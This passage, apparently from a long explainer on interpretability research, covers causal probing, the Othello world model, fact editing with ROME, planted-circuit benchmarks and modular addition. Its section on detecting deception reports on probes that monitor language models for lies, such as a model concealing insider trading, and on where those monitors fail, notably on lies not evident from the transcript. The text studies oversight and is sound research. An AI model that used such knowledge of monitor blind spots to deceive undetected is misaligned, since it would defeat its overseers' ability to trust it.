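An experimenter can also replace a property's value, for example by making the rest of the network process a singular noun as plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on BERT. The task was to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The experimenters altered information about the subject, "boy", and checked whether information about "keys" had also changed.

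They scored each method from 0 to 1 on completeness, which is how fully the target property changed, and on selectivity, which is how little the other property changed. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure. Removal with repeated probes scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, while replacement using the same linear probes scored 1.00 and 0.72. Nonlinear replacement did worse than linear replacement in the last layers but better in the first nine. No method was reliable in every layer.

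The scores come from other probes, so they share some weaknesses of the probes they are meant to check. Canby and colleagues trained these checking probes on separate sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated, which guards against the problem Kumar and colleagues found. But no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the checking probes were not trained on activations like those that removal produces, and removal may be more complete than its score suggests. Canby and colleagues think the idea of removal is itself flawed, and replacement at least has a clear target, the activations for "boys".

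*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) extends these measurements to newer models. It reports perfect completeness for a new method on Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M, and better overall reliability than older methods on most of its tests. A high score shows only that the intervention changed what it was meant to change. To learn whether the network uses the property, the experimenter also has to predict how the intervention should change the network's behaviour.

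### A board inside a network

The board game Othello allows unusually precise predictions. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a transformer trained only on lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves but was not trained to win. There are far too many possible games for the transformer to memorise them all.

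The researchers trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong, while the best probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong. On its own, this might have meant that the more powerful probes were computing the board state instead of reading it from the network.

So the researchers chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed to the opposite colour, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. Suppose three squares in a row are empty, white and black, and black is to play. Black can legally play in the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the edit turns the white disc black, the move no longer traps anything in that row, so the network should stop predicting it unless it traps a disc in another direction. After such edits, the network's predictions nearly always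 matched the legal moves on the edited board, with an average error of about 0.1 moves, compared with 2.7 without the edit. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

This is much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because general damage would be very unlikely to produce the right new set of moves. It also addresses much of the worry about patching along a misleading direction, since each edit has to get many possible moves right at once.

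The linear probes had failed because of their labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same network stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc is black if it belongs to the current player on black's turn or to the opponent on white's, so reading its colour requires comparing two signals, like checking whether two activations have the same sign. A linear probe can't do that. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked, and adding a vector to the activations was enough to edit the network's representation of the board.

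Smaller networks show why the edits were necessary, because the probes' accuracy did not indicate whether editing a network's representation of the board would change its moves as expected. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and that a linear probe read the board from its first layer about as well as from the first layer of larger networks. The edits changed the moves as expected in a network with four layers and one head per layer, but not in the one-layer network.

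Researchers still disagree about how much the network has learned. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models trained on Othello learn the structure and rules of the game rather than memorising patterns. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) argues that the network works out the board with many narrow rules, each covering a particular pattern of discs and moves. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because narrow rules can together produce an accurate representation of the board, which later layers can use. But narrow rules are more likely to fail on unusual positions.

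In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a different doubt. They trained Othello networks further to output whole boards, and found that a wrong board often had exactly the same legal moves as the right one. They concluded that the networks had recovered only enough of the board to work out the next move. The earlier result still holds, since the edits show that the original network uses what the probes find. But the new finding suggests that a network may use a representation of the board to choose moves without having it readily available for other tasks.

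### Detecting deception

Safety researchers hope that probes can reveal when a language model is deceiving someone. They have nothing like the Othello board to check the probe's answers against, and they usually have to train the probe on simple, artificial lies and hope that it works on realistic ones.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, partly with examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, and at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. The probes therefore detected something more general than an instruction to lie.

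Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence. One reason for caution is that deception may be rare. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them and has a 1% false-alarm rate will correctly flag 95 responses and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct.

Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Liars' Bench*, a collection of more than 70,000 lies and honest responses from four models. Existing detectors, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that couldn't be identified from the transcript alone. This is a serious weakness because looking inside the model would be most useful in those cases. A probe that works only when the transcript reveals the lie may just be detecting suspicious text.

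The proof by Kumar and colleagues suggests why this can happen. If the lies in the training data differ from the honest answers in tone or topic, a probe may give weight to those differences even if the model has a good signal for deception. Testing on more examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

Probes for detecting misuse have similar difficulties. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that such probes for its Gemini models often failed when they moved from short inputs to long ones. Redesigned probes did better, and the company has deployed some of them. A misuse probe needs only a signal that stays reliable in the conversations it monitors, whether or not the model uses that signal.

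### When a network represents something

Saying that a network represents a property is a stronger claim than saying that its activations carry information about the property. Millière and Buckner describe three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for representation. The activations must carry information about the property, they must influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and the network must be able to misrepresent the property.

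A probe can provide evidence for the first condition if it works on new kinds of input and if controls make memorising and obvious shortcuts unlikely explanations for its success. The best evidence for the second is an edit that changes behaviour in a specific way, predicted in advance. The Othello network passes this test. Information about phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer doesn't clearly pass it, because removing that information has so little effect.

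Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind claims based on combining probes with ablation. The information must be concentrated in the neurons or directions the researchers chose, the ablation must remove all of it, and the change in behaviour must reflect the property itself. If the first or second assumption fails, the ablation may have little effect even though the network depends on the property. If the third fails, the network may seem to use a property it does not use, as in the example of negation.

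Misrepresentation is harder to establish, because when a probe gives the wrong answer, the error may be in the probe rather than the network. In Othello, researchers could look for cases in which a probe reports a white disc where the disc is black, and the network then suggests a move that would be legal only if the disc were white. One such case could be a coincidence, but if they occurred regularly, the best explanation would be that the network represented the board incorrectly and used that representation to choose its moves.

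For deception, comparable evidence would include edits along the probe's direction that made a model stop or start deceiving people in situations unlike the probe's training examples, without changing the model's factual knowledge or tone. A high AUROC can't replace that evidence, because a probe could have a high AUROC by detecting something that merely accompanies deception.

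## Editing a fact in a language model

In model editing, researchers change a network's weights to make it answer one question differently, for example to correct a mistake or update an old fact. This is the closest thing a neural network has to repair. Like replacing a burnt part in a radio, an edit may work even if the researcher was wrong about the cause of the problem. But the researcher can easily try the same edit in each of the other layers to see whether it works there too.

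### Tracing a fact to a layer

The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find which parts of the model matter for such answers. The method uses three runs. In the first, the researchers store every activation as the model runs normally. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they add the same noise but restore one activation, such as one layer's output at one token, to its value from the first run. The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more that activation matters.

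Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15's output at the last token of the subject's name (for example, "Needle") recovered 8.7 of those points. This effect in the middle layers was a new finding. The last layers also had strong effects at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

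At the last token of the name, restoring the outputs of the MLPs, which process each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention outputs there recovered only up to 1.6. When Meng and colleagues held the MLPs at their noisy values, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so those layers seem to act through the MLPs above them. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

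### Rewriting the weights

Tracing concerns activations, but a trained model must store its facts in its weights, so Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by editing the weights of one MLP. They treated the MLP's final table of weights, W, as a memory. The key, k, is a list of numbers that identifies the subject, and the value is the output Wk, which carries facts about the subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, their method, ROME, first finds the landmark's key, k*. It then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it alters W so that k* produces v*. For any other key k, the output becomes

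Wk + s(v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

and C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. For the Space Needle itself s is 1, so the old value disappears completely. A landmark with an s of 0.1 receives a tenth of the change, and one with an s of 0 receives none.

The edits worked well on a set of deliberately false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of tests with reworded prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to where tracing had shown the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

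### Does a fact's location predict where to edit it?

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it separately for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. ROME normally edits layer 6 of this model, but tracing placed many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If ROME works by replacing a stored fact, it should edit that fact better in layers where tracing finds more of it.

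They edited each fact in nine layers and calculated a rewrite score, the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.80 scores 0.79 / 0.99, or about 0.8. They also expressed the tracing effect as the fraction of the lost probability that is recovered. If noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 and restoring a group of layers brings it back to 0.462, the effect is one half.

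At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation presumably comes from failures in that layer, which left little for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts are a better test because the choice of layer accounts for much less of their variation. For those scores, adding the tracing effect raised the share of variation explained from 27.9% to 30.3%, which is still a weak relation.

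Hase and colleagues then tested whether tracing was more useful for four variants of the edit. They tried each variant with ROME, with a related method called MEMIT that spreads the change over several layers, and with ordinary training restricted to one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores they could explain. Each row uses the method for which tracing helped most.

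| Task, for a university in Spain | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Original task: make the model answer "Sweden" | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Tracing reversal: make it give the answer it gave with noise | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erasure: make "Spain" less likely | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Amplification: make "Spain" more likely | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Forcing: make it answer "Spain" despite noise | 63.4% | 66.6% |

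Tracing helped most with forcing, the task designed to resemble it most closely, but added only 3.2 points even there. The result for erasure is more surprising, since one would expect to need a fact's location to remove it. The main conclusion held for a second model, a second set of facts and a method that set activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts that tracing placed in only a few layers, so the explanation isn't simply that every layer contains part of every fact.

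The two papers' results are compatible. Suppose tracing places one fact in layer 3 and another in layer 15, but both are easiest to edit in layer 9. Layer 9, the average of the two locations, is then a good place to edit both facts, even though layer 3 is not a good place to edit the first or layer 15 the second.

Tracing may also be too unstable to predict much about single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing finds where a model uses a fact in a particular sentence, and that this location may change with the wording.

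### Overriding a fact

An edit to one layer can succeed even if the fact is stored elsewhere, because every layer adds its results to a running total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the score for "Seattle". An edit at layer 22 that adds 10 to "Paris" gives "Paris" the higher score, although the earlier layers still add 4 to "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 can work the same way if its effect lasts through the final layer, or it can change what the later layers receive so that they no longer retrieve "Seattle". Hase and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so.

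Later work supports part of it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask to make the model prefer its original answers again by setting some of the edited layer's weights to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the weights that ROME had edited and restored the preference for the original answer in 82% of edits it had not been trained on. Across three models and two editing methods, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. Since the mask was not trained on these facts, information about the original answers must have survived the edits.

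Holmov and colleagues also traced the edited signal through the model. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the signal was about 35 times its normal strength. Attention in later layers responded strongly to it, while later MLPs contributed much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the excess attention and left those MLPs largely unaffected. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Holmov and colleagues call the masked weights necessary for an edit. That is too strong, since 38% of edits still worked, but ROME clearly relies on those weights.

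Removing an edit doesn't always restore the original answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model whose answer was edited from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". After further training erased the edit, the model's answer was "London". That training also changed other weights, so the example doesn't show that the edit destroyed the original fact.

### Facts that should have changed too

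In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it and leaves others unchanged. For example, if Lionel Messi moves to another team, he may also play in a different league and live in a different country. They counted only successful edits and test questions whose supporting facts the model could already state correctly before the edit. Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%.

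An edit nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, but much less often to the facts it implied. In GPT-2, ROME edits led to the right answer on 26.5% of questions about logical implications, such as whether a new sibling has the same mother. Meng and colleagues had already noted that ROME edits work in only one direction, so changing which city the Space Needle is in does not change which landmark the model associates with Seattle.

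Beginning the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing any weights, beat ROME by more than 10 points in one model and 29 in another. These models could therefore draw many of the right conclusions from a new fact when it was in the prompt, but not when ROME had put it in the weights.

Holmov and colleagues think related facts fail to change because the old fact is still there but suppressed, which can't explain every failure. When Cohen and colleagues examined failures after ROME edits, the model had given its original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant. The survival of the old fact would not cause these errors, though excess attention to the edited signal might cause some of them.

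The way a model stores related facts may also affect whether an edit to one spreads to the others. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that this is more likely when learning either fact would change the model's weights in a similar direction. Learning two facts that are closely related in meaning can still change the weights in different directions, and an edit made in one language may not carry over to another.

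### Damage from repeated edits

Even one edit can harm a model's general ability. A standard measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Holmov and colleagues report that single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to over a million. In the newer Llama 3.2, it rose only from 9.46 to 9.59.

ROME's formula suggests one way damage could accumulate. If an unrelated fact has an s of 0.1 for each of 100 later edits, and those edits shift it in random directions, their combined effect is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as the effect of deliberately editing that fact.

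ROME breaks down much sooner than this. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that after 25 sequential edits, GPT-2 XL had lost all the earlier edits and no longer correctly answered questions that should have been unaffected. An earlier draft attributed this collapse to weight editing in general, but the paper now attributes it to ROME because MEMIT showed no such collapse in GPT-J. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods which take earlier edits into account remain reliable for thousands of edits, and that its own method does so for tens of thousands. Rapid collapse is therefore a problem with particular methods and no longer a good objection to editing in general.

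### Is localisation still useful?

Hase and colleagues argue that the low correlations don't make tracing wrong, because tracing shows where information about a fact appears while the model is answering, whereas editing shows where a change would alter the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites as Meng and colleagues in four models, including some that fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing therefore seems to detect something real about how language models recall facts.

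Researchers also still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in six models and, in each, edited the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined effect, but warned that the weights in those layers do not store facts in isolation. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applied tracing to general rules. A rule's formula and description had their largest effects in earlier layers, while particular instances of the rule had theirs in middle layers, which is a reason to edit both groups of layers.

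Some comparisons favour a careful choice of layer. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model that handles images as well as text, editing layers chosen by tracing scored 75.0 on a detailed test of generalisation, against 70.9 for editing the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, and editing them scored slightly better than editing the traced layers on the matching test of whether other facts stayed the same.

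Where an edit is made can also affect how long it lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that localising mechanisms can make editing more robust. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that, over successive batches of edits, letting an algorithm choose the layer worked better than using a fixed layer, and that editing the neighbouring layers as well worked best. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), layers chosen by how the model's error responds to changes in its weights did 7.9% better over ten successive edits than layers chosen by causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes tracing.

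These results show that some layers are better places to edit, but not that they are better because they store the facts. The paper on orthogonal editing concludes from its results that knowledge is spread across layers. That doesn't follow, since editing several layers might work better simply because it overrides the old answer more effectively.

Putting a fact in one place may make it fragile. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are more easily lost in further training than facts a model learned originally. Its tentative explanation is that an edit is concentrated in the layer that received it, while original knowledge is spread more widely. Edits lasted longer when the further training changed only layers far from the edited one.

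### What a successful edit is evidence for

A successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change the model's answer. Supporting the further claim that those weights held the fact also requires showing that similar edits to other weights fail or do worse. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how much this comparison matters, although they studied truthfulness in general rather than single facts, and edited activations during each run rather than weights.

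Wang and Veitch began with an earlier finding that adjusting 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes, made its answers more truthful, while the same simple adjustment to 16 random heads did much less. They then used training to find the best possible adjustment for each set. With these adjustments, both the chosen heads and the random heads did about as well as retraining all the heads together. Five of 24 single heads picked at random were as effective on their own, and none of the five had stood out in the probing. The original comparison had looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads were special, but it had mostly measured how well one kind of adjustment suited them.

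They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of location. This is right for behaviours that can be controlled from many places, as facts in GPT-J can. An edit would be better evidence if the best available edits failed everywhere else, which would suggest that the location mattered. It would also be better evidence if the facts that follow from the new one changed with it, which would suggest that the model was using the new fact and not just repeating an answer.

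Such evidence matters most when someone edits a model to remove dangerous knowledge, because the model may stop giving the old answer but still contain the information needed to restore it.

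## Testing the methods on networks whose workings are known

Researchers who patch or edit a language model can seldom check the resulting explanation, because nobody has an independent account of how the model works. Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try their methods first on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers can go further by building a network that uses a mechanism they chose, then testing whether they can find that mechanism with a given method.

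### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "x a c x" it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP marks every "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. Each variable has directions in the residual stream that nothing else uses, so researchers know exactly where the network stores it.

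Compiled networks differ from ordinary ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero. A method that simply picked out whatever was active might therefore do well on compiled networks but fail on ordinary ones. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training them to work with fewer dimensions. The network that counts x's worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

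After compression, a network that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The compiled network had represented each number's place in the sorted list by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one seems to have represented it as a single quantity. Making the network more realistic had therefore left Lindner and colleagues without a ground truth, because the program no longer described the network exactly. They regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for a method, not full validation.

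### Training a network around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to implement known circuits, usually taken from compiled programs. They assigned each part of a circuit to a component of a new transformer. During training, they made the same interchange intervention on the circuit and the transformer, replacing a variable's value with its value from a run on another input, and adjusted the transformer's weights until the two gave the same answers.

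An earlier version of this training left a loophole. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned component outputs 3x + 2, and two spare components output x and −x. The spares' outputs cancel, so every answer is right and swapping the assigned component always has the expected effect. But swapping only one spare changes the answer, so the spares are not idle. Gupta and colleagues closed the loophole by also swapping the spare components during training and penalising any change in the answer.

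Gupta and colleagues' collection contains 86 small transformers, and the 16 they studied most closely passed both kinds of swap every time on new inputs. Replacing spare components with their average outputs did not affect the answers, but setting them to zero did, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate. Zeroing may affect the answers because the networks' training allows a spare component to contribute a constant, which zeroing removes but the other interventions preserve.

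The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more closely than compiled networks do. In Gupta and colleagues' example, their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary networks, and they responded more like ordinary networks when the researchers removed the parts that a circuit-finding method had rejected. But the trained networks are tiny, and each performs a single task. Sun and Toneva used the same technique to make networks for testing their comparison of explanations.

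Testing on networks whose workings are known helped settle at least one comparison between methods. Earlier researchers had judged two circuit-finding methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing, largely against circuits that people had worked out by hand, and could not tell which was better. ACDC removes connections one at a time and discards those that make little difference, while subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components off. ACDC was clearly better on the 16 planted networks. If the two methods performed equally well, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 10,000.

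Testing every connection separately is slow, so researchers often use an estimate called attribution patching. They multiply the change in an activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This can go badly wrong when the slope varies. If the output is h² and the patch changes h from 0 to 3, the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0, but the output rises by 9. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the old and new values. At 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 the average slope is 3, so the estimate is 3 × 3 = 9. On the planted networks, attribution patching did poorly without this refinement, but adding it made the method perform about as well as ACDC.

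Gupta and colleagues noticed that the slopes in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they matched their circuits perfectly. The poor result may therefore come partly from an oddity of planted networks. This weakens their claim that the collection is a worst case and that a method that fails on it will also fail on the most advanced language models.

### Scores with and without a known answer

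*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark that includes one planted network and four ordinary language models. The planted network uses a known circuit to choose between names like Mary and John. Each method receives an AUROC score for how well it ranks the circuit's connections above the others, and guessing should score about 0.5.

Nobody knows the right circuits for the ordinary models. For these the benchmark measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative:

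faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

where "nothing" is the preference that remains after ablating every component. If the whole model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 2.5 and the preference with nothing left is −2, faithfulness is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, which is 0.25 short of the whole model. The benchmark averages this gap over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. The table compares the two kinds of score for the task of choosing a name.

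| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, replacement from a contrasting input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than guessing on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time is a poor guide to what happens when many are missing. The second problem is the familiar one of redundancy. Neither problem explains why the method did so well on GPT-2.

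In the two rows for plain attribution patching, taking replacements from a contrasting input was far better than using the mean on GPT-2, but slightly worse on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues had expected such replacements to do well on ordinary models, partly because the benchmark uses the same kind of replacement to test the finished circuit. A good score on GPT-2 may therefore partly reflect a match between the search and the test. However, one planted network is limited evidence, and the random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

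*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes later entries that improved on several of these results. One team averaged the scores from several methods, and another discarded connections whose apparent effect changed sign between samples of the data. But the published results include no scores for the new methods on the planted circuit. They show that some of the new circuits reproduce their models' behavior better, which is weaker evidence that the circuits are right than a good score on the planted circuit would be.

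The benchmark also tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions to fit the proposed variable, usually did best. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without a proposed variable, did no better overall than single neurons. One variable was the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice task. In the best layer of Google's Gemma 2, interventions on that variable had the predicted effect 93% of the time with distributed alignment search, 84% with neurons and 65% with sparse autoencoder features.

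No method did well on the carried 1 in addition. If a model works out 17 + 25 by carrying, then giving it the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should make it answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1, the best method produced the expected change 65% of the time, and in Gemma the results were no better than chance. The models may not carry digits, or they may store the carry in a form that these methods can't detect. Testing the methods on a network built to carry would help show whether they were at fault.

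Arad and colleagues report that non-linear methods did much better at finding variables. These gains need careful checking, because Sutter and colleagues showed that flexible non-linear maps can match an algorithm even to untrained models.

### A network that learned to add

Training can also produce a mechanism simple enough to work out in full. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. With 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7.

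The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. To add two numbers, it combines their angles using the standard identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

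which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because 120 and 7 have the same angle.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k is 1, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If the network also uses k = 30, that wrong answer scores −0.10 at the second frequency, so its total is 0.90, while the right answer's total is 2. An answer that is wrong by 49 scores 0.998 at k = 30 but −0.91 at k = 1, so its total is also well below 2. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

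Any quantity inside the network depends on a and b, and can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, called a Fourier decomposition. The algorithm led Nanda and colleagues to ablate these waves instead of neurons. Removing any of the frequencies that the network appeared to use harmed its answers, but removing all the other frequencies together improved its performance.

Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later suddenly starts getting new sums right. By tracking the waves, they found that the general algorithm had grown gradually before the sudden improvement. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers at first interfere with the general algorithm, and the improvement comes as training removes them. This fits the finding that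 removing the unused frequencies helped, since those frequencies probably carried some leftover memorisation.

Ablation was much more informative here than in the 6502 or GPT-2. The researchers could test all 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113). They had already seen the waves in the weights and activations, and they knew from the equations which waves should matter. Removing neurons one at a time would have revealed much less, because each frequency is spread over many neurons. The researchers tested whether the chosen frequencies were enough, by removing everything else, as well as whether the network needed them.

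Even so, the ablations were better evidence for the frequencies than for the exact trigonometry. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can use the same kind of circle in a different way. They called the original algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza begins by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle, which gives the point

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

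The second pair of brackets depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre of the circle, like a cut through a pizza, and the network can compute the answer from the line. The factor in front determines how far the point is from the centre.

Because of that distance, we can tell the algorithms apart by comparing the strength of the answer across pairs with the same sum. Both 28 + 28 and 0 + 56 make 56. With k = 1, the Clock gives the two sums equally strong signals, but the Pizza gives 0 + 56 a much weaker one. The average of 28 and 28 is on the edge of the circle, while 0 and 56 are almost opposite each other, so their average lies about a seventieth of the way from the centre to the edge. For that sum, a network using the Pizza has to depend on its other frequencies. Removing a frequency would harm either algorithm, so the ablation alone can't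 distinguish them.

Zhong and colleagues found that which algorithm a network learned depended on details such as how much it used attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that simple networks with one hidden layer and no attention can use every available frequency, which would be 56 for 113 numbers. Which frequencies a network uses may also depend on its random starting weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a "lottery ticket" mechanism in which these weights give some frequencies an advantage.

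It is debatable whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that the various solutions share a single, more abstract algorithm. Both views could be right, since two networks can follow the same general strategy through different steps. Someone who wants to predict what a network does with the inputs 0 and 56 still needs to know its steps.

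### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights is a useful control for the opposite mistake, finding a mechanism where there is none. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers produced features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. They measured interpretability with an automated test in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes it. The test then scores the description on how well it predicts where else the feature will be active.

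A transformer with random weights still gives the word "dog" the same starting numbers every time, so its later activations contain traces of the word. A feature that is active on "dog" therefore has a simple and accurate description, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. This makes a high interpretability score poor evidence that training produced the feature. Features in trained networks could still be meaningful, because a trained network might use the same signal, but an intervention would be needed to find out whether it does.

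Maxime Méloux and colleagues made a broader argument in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent activity in its brain. The scanner divides its image into thousands of small volumes, and testing so many produces false alarms, as it can in the yeast experiments. The apparent activity disappeared after a standard correction for the number of tests.

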